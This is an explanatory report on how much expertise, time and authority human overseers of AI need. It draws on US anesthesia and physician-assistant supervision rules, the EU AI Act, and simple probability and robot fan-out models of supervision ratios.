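# How much expertise human overseers of AI work need

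## What overseeing AI work means and why medicine has relevant data

Human oversight of AI means that a person, the overseer, checks an AI system's work and can step in when it goes wrong. Lawmakers in Europe and elsewhere require oversight for high-risk uses of AI, and hospitals and software companies already rely on it. Whether it prevents harm depends on how much one overseer has to watch, what they know, and what they can do once a problem appears. Researchers have only a few years of evidence on this for modern AI but far more for human workers, much of it from American hospitals, where physicians supervise nurses who give anesthesia and assistants who diagnose and prescribe.

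*Influence of Supervision Ratios by Anesthesiologists on First-case Starts and Critical Portions* (Epstein and Dexter, 2012) gives an example of two anesthesiologists, physicians who specialize in anesthesia, each supervising three operating rooms. Dr. Smith covers rooms 1 to 3 and Dr. Jones covers rooms 4 to 6, while someone else gives the anesthesia in each room, typically a nurse anesthetist (a nurse with advanced training in anesthesia). At 7:15, each physician has one patient ready for induction, the step that puts a patient to sleep, and attends to that patient. At 7:30, two of Smith's patients are ready at once, so Jones takes one. At 8:35, Jones is in room 5 with a patient who has severe bronchospasm and too little oxygen, Smith is in room 6 watching the removal of a breathing tube, and the patient in room 4 has to wait because neither physician is free.

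*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a software engineer with three AI coding agents, which are programs that write, run and test code on their own from a written request. One agent builds a feature, another fixes a bug and a third writes tests. The agent fixing the bug stops to ask a question, and the engineer answers while the others carry on. When the feature is done, the engineer reviews it and asks for a dark theme. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers who work this way, eight of whom usually ran three sessions at once. Errors and requests for clarification needed an immediate response, but the developers missed these events most consistently. Several would switch to a window and find that an agent had been waiting for an answer. One developer caught up by reading the agents' notes and did not look at the code.

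An anesthesiologist supervising nurse anesthetists and a person overseeing AI both have to decide where to look next. They differ mainly in what they know. The anesthesiologist has trained for longer than the nurse anesthetist and can usually take over the case, whereas the overseer of AI may know less than the system does. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) points out the irony that developers often build an AI system to outperform human experts, and those same experts then become its overseers. It gives AI diagnosis as a typical case.

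The medical results apply only partly to AI. If patients do better when a physician supervises the nurse anesthetist, the physician's extra training may be the reason, and an overseer of AI may not have that advantage. If patients do no better, that suggests overseers who know less than the system may not help either, though it could also mean that nurse anesthetists make too few mistakes for a supervisor to catch many.

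### Ratio, expertise and authority

Anyone who sets up oversight can vary three things. The supervision ratio is the number of workers, human or AI, that one overseer covers at once, written 1:3 for one overseer and three workers. Expertise is what the overseer knows about the work and how it goes wrong. Intervention authority is the overseer's actual power to stop, change or reverse the work, including the time and access needed to use it.

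A ratio alone is a poor guide to an overseer's workload, because the schedule also affects how often several workers need the overseer at once. Epstein and Dexter took a year of records from 24 operating rooms at a Philadelphia hospital and marked the minutes when an anesthesiologist should be present. They then counted the days when, for at least five minutes in a row, the rooms needed more anesthesiologists than were available. With one anesthesiologist for every two rooms, this would have happened on 35% of days, and with one for every three, on 99%. Demand was heaviest before 8 a.m., when the day's first patients were all being anesthetized. With those early minutes left out, as if the hospital had staggered its start times, the figure for one anesthesiologist per three rooms fell to 14%, not counting staff breaks.

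An overseer's expertise includes knowing how to supervise as well as how to do the work. British consultants have long supervised trainees, but Hanmer, Tsai and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling the economic constraints and consequences of anaesthesia associate expansion*, note that nobody has prepared them to supervise permanent staff who are not there to learn. An overseer also has to recognize failures. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, treat this as the one ability every form of oversight requires, since people cannot use their power to correct an error they haven't noticed.

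Authority is the easiest of the three to fake. Sterz and colleagues mention an AI tool that assesses university applications, where it might be enough for the overseer to be able to overrule the tool and report problems to its supplier. But suppose an admissions officer signs off every assessment, and the university sends out offers from the tool's list whether or not the officer objects. The same students get in as would without the officer. Sterz and colleagues call such powers "pseudo-options" and include a stop button that does not work among them. Even a real veto would help little if the officer had only ten seconds per file. That is why Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, the summary of a 2026 commentary, lists time to assess the output and practical ability to intervene as conditions separate from the formal authority to object.

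Seeing AI agents' work more clearly does not necessarily give people more control over it. Long and colleagues built a dashboard that showed developers which agent needed their attention. In short coding tasks, 16 developers finished 63% more work with the dashboard and, at their busiest, supervised about one more agent at a time. The developers did not report significantly more control over the agents or more success in redirecting them.

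### When the overseer looks

Oversight also differs in timing. Prospective review happens before the work takes effect, as when an anesthesiologist discusses the plan before surgery. Concurrent review happens while the work is under way, as when an anesthesiologist stands in the room at induction. Retrospective review happens afterwards, as when a department goes through the records a month later. Work may take effect well after the worker has finished, so an engineer who reads an agent's completed code before it reaches any user is still reviewing prospectively.

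Manheim and Homewood argue that live monitoring works only if the person understands the system and can react before the harm is done. They doubt that live monitoring of AI changes to complex software meets this condition, because even its developers often do not understand what a change will affect. Retrospective review depends on whether anyone can undo the damage. A bank can often reverse a fraudulent payment, but nobody can reverse the harm from ten minutes without oxygen, which is one reason having the supervisor in the room matters so much in anesthesia.

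Developers who supervise agents spread their effort over all of these points. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers at work for *The Work Behind Delegation* and identified seven stages of supervision, from planning through monitoring and review to updating the standing instructions that agents reuse. They also studied developers' discussions on Reddit and found that people concentrated their effort in planning, before the agent had written anything, and handed some of the checking to other agents.

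### Nurse anesthetists, physician assistants and their supervisors

Nurse anesthetists in the United States are formally called certified registered nurse anesthetists, or CRNAs. More than 67,000 are in practice, according to *Become a CRNA*, a 2026 page from the profession's own association, the AANA. Candidates need a bachelor's degree, a nursing license and at least a year in critical care before a doctoral program of 36 to 51 months, for a total of eight years or more after high school. After an undergraduate degree, an anesthesiologist spends four years in medical school and another four to six in residency and fellowship, according to Becker's ASC Review's *Fighting scope creep*.

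Anesthesiologists and nurse anesthetists disagree about how much their training differs. The American Society of Anesthesiologists (2020) says its members have 12,000 to 16,000 hours of clinical training and nurse anesthetists have 2,500. AANA says new nurse anesthetists average 9,432 hours of clinical experience. Both figures for nurse anesthetists may be right. The nurse anesthesia program at OHSU, a university in Oregon, includes 2,000 clinical hours, so AANA's figure probably includes the years nurses spend in intensive care before they apply. The two figures differ by nearly 7,000 hours, or about three and a half years of a nurse's work. Whether those hours should count depends on how much intensive care nursing teaches about anesthesia, and each association has an interest in the answer.

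Physician assistants are generalists. They "examine, diagnose, and treat patients under the supervision of a physician", according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Physician Assistants*, which reports 162,700 such jobs in 2024. Their master's programs usually last 27 months and include 2,000 hours of clinical rotations, according to *What is a PA?* from AAPA, their professional association. Medical school involves about 38 months of teaching, according to AAPA's *PA Education*, and physicians then complete years of residency. Britain has a similar role, called physician associate until 2025.

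Supervisors' work varies. In anesthesia, supervision is often direct, meaning that the overseer is present or sees each case, but only for parts of the operation. Epstein and Dexter list the tasks that require the anesthesiologist in the room, including induction, turning the patient face down, and emergence, when the patient wakes and the breathing tube comes out. Between these tasks, the nurse anesthetist works alone with the anesthesiologist on call nearby. Some of Epstein and Dexter's colleagues saw no need for the anesthesiologist to attend induction or emergence in a straightforward case with an experienced nurse anesthetist, as long as the anesthesiologist was immediately available. Some hospitals have no anesthesiologist to call. AANA reports that half of rural American hospitals rely on nurse anesthetists alone for anesthesia in childbirth.

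Physicians more often supervise physician assistants indirectly. They are available for questions or review some of the records later, and may never meet the patient. A missed diagnosis can also stay hidden for months, whereas an operating room monitor sounds an alarm within seconds of a fall in oxygen. In that respect, the physician assistant is the closer parallel to an AI system that diagnoses or prescribes.

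### How to read the outcome studies

This record is useful for three reasons. First, it is large. Nurse anesthetists give more than 58.5 million anesthetics a year by AANA's count, and a difference in something as rare as death under anesthesia can be detected only in numbers that large. Second, hospitals record the harm. Michigan Medicine's *surgery risks go up depending upon anesthesiologists workload* describes a study of anesthesiologists' staffing ratios that counted deaths within 30 days and six kinds of complication. Software teams seldom have such clear outcomes to count. Third, the rules differ between places and years. In 2001 Medicare, the federal insurance program for older and disabled Americans, began to let state governors opt out of its requirement that a physician supervise nurse anesthetists, and 25 states and Guam have since done so.

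Most of the studies report an odds ratio. The odds of death in a group are the number of patients who died divided by the number who lived, and the odds ratio is one group's odds divided by the other's. A ratio of 1 means no difference. Here is an invented example with 1,000 patients in each group:

| | With a supervising physician | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Healthier patients | 2 deaths among 200 | 8 deaths among 800 |
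| Sicker patients | 40 deaths among 800 | 10 deaths among 200 |
| All patients | 42 deaths among 1,000 | 18 deaths among 1,000 |

With a supervisor the odds of death are 42 to 958, or about 0.044. Without one they are 18 to 982, or about 0.018. The odds ratio is 2.4, as if supervision more than doubled the danger. (For rare outcomes the odds ratio comes close to the plain ratio of the risks, here 42 to 18, or 2.3.)

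The rows for each kind of patient show the same death rate under both arrangements, 1 in 100 for healthier patients and 5 in 100 for sicker ones. The supervised group did worse overall only because it had four times as many sicker patients, which can easily happen when a hospital sends its hard cases to the teams with a physician. Researchers use the term "case mix" for how sick the patients are and how difficult their procedures are. Adjusting for case mix means comparing similar patients, and in this example it brings the odds ratio down to exactly 1. Real studies adjust with statistical models that include age, diagnoses, type of surgery and many other factors.

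Researchers can adjust only for what is in the record. If a surgeon sees that a patient is frail and asks for an anesthesiologist, but the record shows only an age and a diagnosis, the statistical model will attribute the effects of the frailty to the anesthesiologist. Hanmer and colleagues find the American studies of unsupervised nurse anesthetists contradictory, and think the true effect is almost impossible to establish because adjusting for patient factors is so difficult.

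A natural experiment offers a partial way around this. Researchers look for an event, such as a change in the law, that alters who gets supervision for reasons unrelated to how sick patients are. They also need a comparison group. If deaths fall from 20 to 17 per 1,000 operations in states that drop the supervision rule, but fall by the same amount over the same years in states that keep it, the decline is not evidence that dropping the rule helped. The comparison is imperfect because states choose whether to opt out, and those that do may differ from the rest. A hospital can also keep its anesthesiologists supervising long after the law stops requiring it, in which case the study measures the effect of the rule change but provides little evidence about the effect of supervision itself.

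## What existing rules require of supervisors

Medicare has two separate rules about supervising nurse anesthetists. One sets out what an anesthesiologist must do to be paid for supervising, and it includes a supervision ratio. The other is a condition hospitals must meet to take part in Medicare. It lets the surgeon be the supervisor and sets no ratio.

### Seven tasks and four cases

Medicare calls the paid arrangement medical direction. For each patient, the anesthesiologist has to do seven things, listed in eCFR's *Services Furnished by Physicians in Providers*, part of the online edition of federal regulations:

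1. examine and evaluate the patient before the anesthetic
2. prescribe the anesthesia plan
3. take part personally in the most demanding parts of the plan, including induction and emergence where the case has them
4. make sure that a qualified person does whatever the physician does not do
5. monitor the anesthetic at frequent intervals
6. stay physically present and available to diagnose and treat emergencies at once
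7. provide whatever care the patient needs after the anesthetic

The anesthesiologist may direct at most four cases at once and may not do other work that interferes with these tasks. The anesthesiologist must also document in the patient's record that the conditions were met.

This oversight is unusually thorough. The anesthesiologist writes the plan before the worker starts, attends the riskiest minutes and stays close enough to take over, whereas many overseers of AI receive a finished output and decide whether to accept it. It is also hard to do for four patients at once. At the hospital Epstein and Dexter studied, one anesthesiologist usually could not cover even three rooms during the early-morning rush, so a hospital can keep to the limit of four and still be unable to have the anesthesiologist present at every induction.

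Medicare pays less when an anesthesiologist takes on a fifth overlapping case, but does not forbid it. *Anesthesia and Pain Management*, guidance from Noridian, a company that processes Medicare claims, uses the term "medical supervision" for this looser arrangement, in which the anesthesiologist is involved in more than four overlapping cases and does not perform all seven services.

Medicare prices anesthesia in units, some for the type of procedure and one for every 15 minutes. A hypothetical two-hour operation might be worth 5 units for the procedure and 8 for the time. An anesthesiologist who directs the case gets half of the 13 units, so directing four such cases at once brings in 26. With five cases, Medicare's claims manual allows only 3 units per case, plus 1 if the physician can document being there at induction, for a total of at most 20. The limit of four therefore works as a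 financial incentive, and a hospital willing to absorb the loss can exceed it.

### When the surgeon is the supervisor

The hospital rule is much less demanding. Under eCFR's *Condition of participation*, a qualified physician must direct the hospital's overall anesthesia service. In the operating room, either an immediately available anesthesiologist or the "operating practitioner", usually the surgeon, can supervise the nurse anesthetist. For critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural, the corresponding eCFR rule mentions only the operating practitioner.

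A surgeon who supervises a nurse anesthetist may know little about anesthesia, because surgeons train to operate and neither rule requires them to have any anesthetic training before they supervise. Suppose a patient's blood pressure falls sharply during a bowel operation. The surgeon can see whether the patient is bleeding and has the authority to stop operating, which may save the patient. But if the anesthetic is the cause, the nurse anesthetist probably knows more about it than the surgeon, who is also busy operating.

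The same federal rules are stricter about anesthesiologist's assistants, who also give anesthesia but must work under an anesthesiologist rather than a surgeon. So the government requires the supervisor to have anesthetic expertise for one kind of worker, but accepts a surgeon's general medical training for another kind that it trusts more.

In the outcome research, "physician supervision" can mean supervision by an anesthesiologist who planned the anesthetic and attended induction, or by a surgeon who did neither. A study that finds no benefit from supervision in general could be averaging the two. The surgeon is the closer parallel to many overseers of AI, since both have the power to stop the work but know less about it than the person or system doing it.

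### How a state opts out

States can drop the hospital rule but not the payment rule. The exemption dates from November 2001, when the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the agency that runs Medicare, published *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Hospital Conditions of Participation* (2001). It kept the federal supervision requirement but let governors ask for an exemption. It also withdrew a rule the agency had issued that January to end the requirement altogether.

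To opt out, a governor only has to submit a letter attesting that they have consulted the state's boards of medicine and nursing, that opting out is in the best interests of the state's citizens, and that it is consistent with state law. According to the American Association of Nurse Anesthesiology's *Fact Sheet Concerning State Opt-Outs And November 13, 2001 CMS Rule* (2026), the exemption takes effect when the governor submits the letter, and Medicare accepts the letter "on face value", without examining the governor's reasons. Governors can withdraw just as easily. Montana opted out in January 2004, and a new governor reversed this in May 2005, then restored it a month later.

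Vermont and Ohio opted out in July 2026, bringing the total to 27 states and Guam. Utah and Wyoming have opted out only for critical access hospitals and certain other small or rural hospitals. In August, twelve medical organizations urged the mayor of Washington, DC, to keep the requirement. Their letter, posted by the oral surgeons' association AAOMS (2026), argued that the district, being fully urban, had no shortage of anesthesia care for an opt-out to solve. In September the mayor removed what the American Association of Nurse Anesthesiology's *Washington DC Removes Barriers to Timely Surgical Care* (2026) calls "antiquated barriers" to nurse anesthetists' work.

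An opt-out lifts only one federal condition, and the state's own laws still apply. States usually change their own law before opting out, as Ohio did. An Ohio law that took effect on June 8, 2026 requires nurse anesthetists to collaborate with a physician, dentist or podiatrist rather than work under supervision, as Becker's ASC Review's *Another state opts out of federal CRNA supervision requirements* reports. The governor sent the opt-out letter to Medicare on July 10. An Ohio hospital can still require an anesthesiologist in every case.

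The two professions describe the state laws very differently. The American Association of Nurse Anesthesiology counts 45 states with no physician "supervision" requirement for nurse anesthetists in their nursing or medical laws. The American Society of Anesthesiologists (2026) quotes one of its officials as writing that nearly all states require "supervision or other oversight". Much of the disagreement is about words. The nurses' count falls to 33 states when it also considers hospital licensing laws and requirements for physician "direction". Researchers who reviewed state laws in 1998 found 18 states where nurse anesthetists could practice independently, but 17 of those had some limit, such as a collaborative relationship with a physician or a physician at the head of the anesthesia service. Whether such limits count as oversight is partly subjective, but the question matters for outcome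 studies because a researcher who sorts states by opt-out status may put very similar working arrangements into opposite groups.

### Physician assistants: from supervision to collaboration

States set most of the rules for physician assistants, and nearly all require some physician supervision or collaboration, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians' guide *Legal requirements for supervising non-physician clinicians*. The academy's own policy is stricter than many of these laws. Under it, the physician should keep reviewing the assistant's work and records and should be reachable, in person or electronically, whenever the assistant is caring for patients. The two should also practice in compatible fields. A geriatrician, for example, should not supervise someone who mainly sees children, and by that standard a surgeon is a poor match for supervising an anesthetic.

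State laws have used three main tools: a cap on how many assistants one physician supervises, a requirement to review charts, and a schedule of contact. Texas has kept all three in some form. A Texas physician may sign prescribing agreements with the equivalent of at most seven full-time physician assistants and advanced practice nurses. The parties must meet at least monthly and review charts, but they decide how many to review. The cap does not apply in hospitals or in practices that serve medically underserved populations. The hospital exception may make sense, since other physicians are usually nearby. The other exception responds to a shortage of physicians and is unrelated to how many assistants one physician can safely supervise.

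California still requires physicians to supervise physician assistants, but it no longer sets a minimum share of charts to review. Until 2020, a supervising physician who relied on written protocols had to review and sign at least 5% of the charts of patients treated under them. A law that took effect that year left the details to a practice agreement between the physician and the assistant. The physician must be reachable by phone or another electronic link while the assistant sees patients, but does not have to be in the building.

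In 2019 North Dakota went further and stopped requiring most physician assistants to have a written agreement with a physician. Assistants must consult a physician or another suitable clinician, or refer the patient, when the patient's condition calls for it. The worker, rather than the overseer, therefore decides when to involve someone else. This works if assistants recognize when a case is beyond their competence. An assistant who is confidently wrong has no reason to consult anyone, and an AI system that passes on only the cases it rates as uncertain will not pass on its confident mistakes. Britain has been moving in the opposite direction since 2025, when the government-commissioned Leng review recommended tighter limits on which patients physician assistants can be the first to see.

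### What the EU asks of people who oversee AI

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the most detailed general law on overseeing AI. Its oversight duties cover "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. Article 14 requires the companies that build these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Article 26 specifies whom the organizations that use them must put in charge of oversight.

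Under Article 14, the overseer must be able to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to spot malfunctions and unexpected results
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other information shows that it is wrong
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a given case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
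- intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar

Article 26 requires the organization to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and to give them the support they need. The organization must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it appears to present a serious risk, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. The Act explicitly mentions expertise and authority, which Medicare's hospital rule does not do for surgeons. But it does not define how much competence is necessary or limit how many systems or decisions one person may oversee. A company could give an overseer proper training and a working override, then give that person 2,000 decisions a day to review. A regulator would have to argue that the oversight was ineffective without a numerical limit to cite.

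The Act has one rule on how many people must oversee a decision. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as by matching a face in a crowd to a database, the organization may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Lawmakers required this because a wrong match can have serious consequences. National or EU lawmakers can waive the requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a wrong match can lead to arrest, if they consider two checks disproportionate.

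These duties were originally due to apply to uses such as hiring and credit from August 2, 2026, and to AI inside regulated products such as medical devices a year later. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes in more detail what a competent overseer needs. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) is practical guidance and does not interpret the law. It recommends expertise in the field where decisions are hard to judge without it, so a person checking an AI system that reads MRI scans may need to know radiology. It also recommends training in the particular system, covering how it works, where it fails, how to take back control, and which kind of error does more harm.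 A bank's overseer might worry about blocking honest customers, while one in breast cancer screening should worry more about missed tumors. The training should include real examples of the system's failures, since research has found that seeing failures during training can reduce automation bias.

The EDPS also treats time and freedom from reprisal as part of oversight, and a Polish example shows why. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisors had the formal authority to change the result, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from their superiors. An advisor in this position might still have met much of Article 14 on paper, since the software did allow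 overrides.

### Which rules set a number, and why

| Rule | Ratio | Supervisor's expertise | Intervention authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare medical direction | At most 4 overlapping cases | Physician, normally an anesthesiologist | Writes the plan, attends the demanding parts, stays available for emergencies |
| Medicare medical supervision | More than 4 cases, with no federal maximum | Anesthesiologist | Does not perform all seven tasks |
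| Medicare hospital rule | None | Surgeon with no required anesthetic training, or an anesthesiologist | Surgeon can stop operating; anesthesiologist must be immediately available |
| The same rule after an opt-out | None | No federal requirement | Left to state law and the hospital |
| Texas, physician assistants | Equivalent of 7 full-time, with exceptions | Physician | Prescribing agreement, monthly meetings, chart review |
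| California, physician assistants | A cap, separate from the chart rules | Physician | Practice agreement, reachable during visits |
| North Dakota, most physician assistants | None | Physician or other suitable clinician | Mostly when the assistant asks |
| EU AI Act | No limit per overseer; 2 people for certain biometric matches | "Necessary" competence and training, undefined | Override, reverse or stop |

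None of these laws cites outcome evidence for the number it sets. Medicare's regulation limits medical direction to four cases without giving a study or any other reason for that number. Texas law sets a limit of seven, also without giving a reason. The AI Act's lawmakers gave a sensible reason for requiring a second check on biometric matches, but they cited no evidence that two people catch many more false matches than one.

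A numerical limit can still be useful without such evidence, because an inspector can check it by counting cases, while "competence" is open to dispute. Even a rough limit may prevent the worst arrangements. But it would be a mistake to copy Medicare's 1:4 into a rule for AI on the assumption that somebody had tested it. The American Association of Nurse Anesthesiology argues that the one-to-four policy adds to costs without improving care, according to the Washington Examiner's *Nurse anesthesiologists lobby Oz to cut ‘red tape’ in industry*. In 2025 the association asked the government to rescind the hospital supervision requirement entirely.

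When Medicare let states opt out of its supervision requirement in 2001, it announced that a federal research agency would compare anesthesia outcomes in states that opted out with those in states that did not. The American Association of Nurse Anesthesiology wrote in 2026 that, to its knowledge, the agency had never begun the comparison. Outside researchers have made it instead.

### Treating medical AI as a junior clinician

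Some legal scholars and physicians want to apply these arrangements to AI. *The oversight of autonomous artificial intelligence* (Morrell, Shachar and Weiss, 2022) bases its proposal on the rules for nurse practitioners, nurses with advanced training who can diagnose and prescribe. Some states let them work independently, some require collaboration with a physician, and some require supervision. Under the proposal, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which already evaluates medical devices, would assign each autonomous AI product to one of the same three tiers. A low-risk product might work alone, while a riskier one would need a physician's direct oversight.

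These tiers would let regulators match the amount of oversight to the product, which a simple yes-or-no approval would not. The main drawback is scale. A nurse practitioner sees few enough patients in a day that a collaborating physician can more or less keep up. If an AI system handles 10,000 consultations a day and a physician needs two minutes to check each one, checking them all would take 333 hours, or about 42 physicians working eight-hour shifts. Direct oversight would then use up much of the labor the system was meant to save, while looser collaboration would leave most consultations unchecked. Physicians could check a sample, but the EDPS warns that sampling usually finds errors after the decisions have taken effect, and that it doesn't protect people whose cases fall outside the sample. The laws on nurse practitioners were not written for a system that can see so many patients at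 once, so the tiers also need a supervision ratio or a sampling rule.

Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* summarizes a fuller version that Bressman, Shachar and colleagues proposed in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in November 2025. They would license generative AI much as states license clinicians. A system would first pass the equivalent of national board examinations, then work under supervision in selected health systems, as a new physician does in residency. Its license would specify which tasks it may do, for which patients and with how much autonomy. Each hospital could grant narrower privileges and withdraw them if results were poor. For restricted licenses and riskier tasks, the supervising clinician and the institution would be liable for harm, and liability would move to the developer as the system gained autonomy. Utah is already trying a related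 idea for AI prescribing, in which physician review loosens in phases.

The liability rule is somewhat questionable. It gives the supervising clinician a strong reason to be careful, but care does not help much with errors the clinician cannot recognize. The developer may be better placed to fix those errors, but would bear less of the liability while the system is still on probation.

A more basic difficulty is that a license assumes the licensed party stays roughly the same. Physicians change little from one month to the next, but a developer can replace a model overnight, and the new version may do better on average while failing on patients the old one handled well. Bressman and colleagues propose rerunning the benchmarks every year and having hospitals monitor quality in between, with the power to switch a model off. This would catch a large decline in a common task fairly quickly, but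 it could miss a decline in a rare one for months because a single hospital might see only a few patients who need it. Regulators could require a new examination after every significant update, but this would also delay fixes for known dangers.

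## How ratio, skill and authority combine in theory

None of the laws that set a supervision ratio explains where the number came from, but simple probability shows what a sensible ratio would depend on. Similar arithmetic shows how skilled an overseer must be before oversight reduces errors, and how much of that skill is wasted if the overseer cannot act in time.

### When two workers need the overseer at once

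Suppose an overseer covers N workers, and at any moment each of them needs the overseer with probability p, whatever the others are doing. The chance that nobody needs the overseer is (1 − p)^N. The chance that exactly one worker does is Np(1 − p)^(N−1), because any of the N could be the one. The overseer can cope with both situations. In every other case at least two workers need the overseer at once, so the chance of a clash is:

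P(clash) = 1 − (1 − p)^N − Np(1 − p)^(N−1)

If each worker needs the overseer 10% of the time, the chance of a clash, where at least two workers need the overseer at once, is 1.0% with two workers, 2.8% with three, 5.2% with four and 26% with ten. Going from two workers to four makes a clash about five times as likely because the number of pairs that can clash rises from one to six.

These are the chances at a single moment. Over an eight-hour day of 48 separate ten-minute periods, the chance of at least one clash rises to 38% with two workers, 74% with three and 92% with four. A clash may not matter much if the worker who has to wait is a coding agent with a question about fonts, but it matters a great deal if that worker is a nurse anesthetist whose patient has stopped breathing.

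The formula assumes that workers run into trouble independently. That is roughly right for emergencies in neighboring operating rooms, since one patient's bleeding does not cause another's, but it may be wrong for copies of one AI model. If the developer releases a faulty update, or a website that all the copies use changes its layout, every copy could fail within the same few minutes. Even different models tend to make the same mistakes, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that this tendency is stronger when the models share a developer or a base architecture, both of which copies of one model have in common.

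Suppose that, with probability c, a common cause makes every worker need the overseer at once. Otherwise, each worker independently needs the overseer with probability q. To keep each worker's overall chance of needing the overseer at 10%, q must equal (0.1 − c)/(1 − c). The chance of a clash is then c plus (1 − c) times the original formula, with q in place of p.

| | No common cause | Common cause 2% of the time | Common cause 5% of the time |
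|---|---|---|---|
| Clash among 2 workers | 1.0% | 2.7% | 5.3% |
| Clash among 3 workers | 2.8% | 3.9% | 5.8% |
| Clash among 4 workers | 5.2% | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| All 4 workers at once | 0.01% | 2.0% | 5.0% |

With four workers, the common cause hardly changes how often clashes happen, but it makes them much worse. The chance that all four need the overseer together rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50 or even 1 in 20. The common cause also makes lowering the ratio less effective. Going from four workers to two prevents four fifths of clashes without a common cause, but less than a fifth when the common cause occurs 5% of the time. A company that runs many copies of one model may therefore gain more from a button that pauses all of them than from hiring a second overseer.

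### The morning rush in the operating rooms

Operating rooms have their own common cause, the schedule. In the 15,656 anesthesia records that Epstein and Dexter analyzed, most of the minutes that required an anesthesiologist in the room came from planned steps such as induction, which ran from the patient's arrival in the room until three minutes after the breathing tube went in. Physical problems, such as blood oxygen below 90% for two minutes, accounted for only about 15% of them.

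At a ratio of 1:2, the hospital would have run short of anesthesiologists on 35% of days because most rooms start their first case at about the same time. On at least 96% of days, the need for anesthesiologists peaked by 8 a.m. Independent emergencies could not explain such frequent shortages. The hospital would have 12 anesthesiologists for its 24 rooms, so a shortage means that at least 13 rooms need one at once. If each room independently needed an anesthesiologist 10% of the time, the chance of this at any given moment would be less than 1 in 10 million. Even at 20%, it would be about 1 in 5,000.

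Without the early rush, and allowing for staff breaks, there would have been shortages on 2% of days at a ratio of 1:2 and still on 62% of days at 1:3. The hospital would need extra staff to cover those breaks, which would offset some of the savings from employing fewer anesthesiologists.

These figures assume that any free anesthesiologist can step into any room, which makes a large difference. Suppose again that each room independently needs an anesthesiologist 10% of the time. If 12 anesthesiologists had two rooms each and never helped one another, at least one of them would be needed in both rooms at once 11% of the time. If they shared all 24 rooms, they would almost never run short. A French simulation, whose predictions Epstein and Dexter set out to test, also found fewer shortages in larger suites, and far fewer when the hospital had one spare anesthesiologist with no assigned rooms.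 But sharing works only if overseers are interchangeable. Epstein and Dexter acknowledge that a substitute may give worse care to a complex patient, or to one whose treatment the first anesthesiologist has already discussed at length. Similarly, an engineer who takes over a colleague's AI agents would have to find out what each agent is supposed to be doing.

Epstein and Dexter calculated these shortages from records rather than observing patients going without a supervisor. In many cases the only consequence would have been starting late, by about 22 minutes on average. Only outcome studies can show whether patients come to more harm at higher ratios.

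### How many robots one person can supervise

Researchers who study people supervising several robots approach the ratio from another direction, by asking how long each robot can go without help. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, introduced measures for this. Neglect time is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to get it working well again. Fan-out, the number of robots one person can handle, follows from these:

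fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a coding agent works for 20 minutes before it needs attention, and the engineer takes 5 minutes to read its work and give it new instructions. While that agent works, the engineer has time for four others at 5 minutes each, so the fan-out is 20/5 + 1 = 5. A driver can't neglect a moving car for more than a moment, so the fan-out for cars is about 1. At the other extreme, in *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood mention factory robots that run for days or months after a day of setup.

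The formula overestimates how many agents the engineer can oversee, in several ways. It leaves the engineer no spare time, since five agents at 5 minutes each fill the whole 25-minute cycle. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators did significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, the engineer should have no more than three agents, since four would take up 80% of the cycle.

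It also leaves out waiting. A robot may wait because the person is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs anything. Cummings and Mitchell add this waiting time to the interaction time, so if each agent in the example also waits 5 minutes, the fan-out falls to 20/10 + 1 = 3. They tested the idea on 12 people, most with some experience as pilots, who each supervised four simulated military drones. Waiting in a queue averaged 35 seconds, while waiting for the operator to notice a problem averaged 264 seconds. Including the waiting reduced the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped. The 36% reduction was for software that armed and fired the weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds.

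Another version of the software warned operators about upcoming busy periods and suggested changes to the schedule. The operators became absorbed in improving the schedule and lost track of the drones. Each group had only three people, so the exact percentages are not very reliable, but operators failing to notice that drones needed them was plausibly a bigger problem than drones queuing for attention. Long and colleagues' developers also found that they had left agents waiting for an answer without realizing it.

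Neglect time is hard to measure because it depends on the person as well as the robot. Olsen and Wood first placed simulated robots at random and timed how long they ran before getting stuck. This overestimated neglect time, because real users often saw trouble coming and stepped in early, or did not trust the robot and gave it only short tasks. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates how long a robot can work alone from how long the person thinks it can. In its experiment, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots people could handle. The further a person's estimate was from the robot's real ability, the further actual fan-out fell below its potential.

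Interaction time may also be longer for AI agents than for simple robots. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes the details that users must review as dense, lengthy and rapidly generated. Agents can save the person's time by asking fewer questions. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) gives the example of an agent building a daily sales report that needs to know which time zone defines a business day. If the agent can work this out itself, the person has more attention for other agents, but if it guesses wrong, every daily total may be off and nothing in the report would look unusual.

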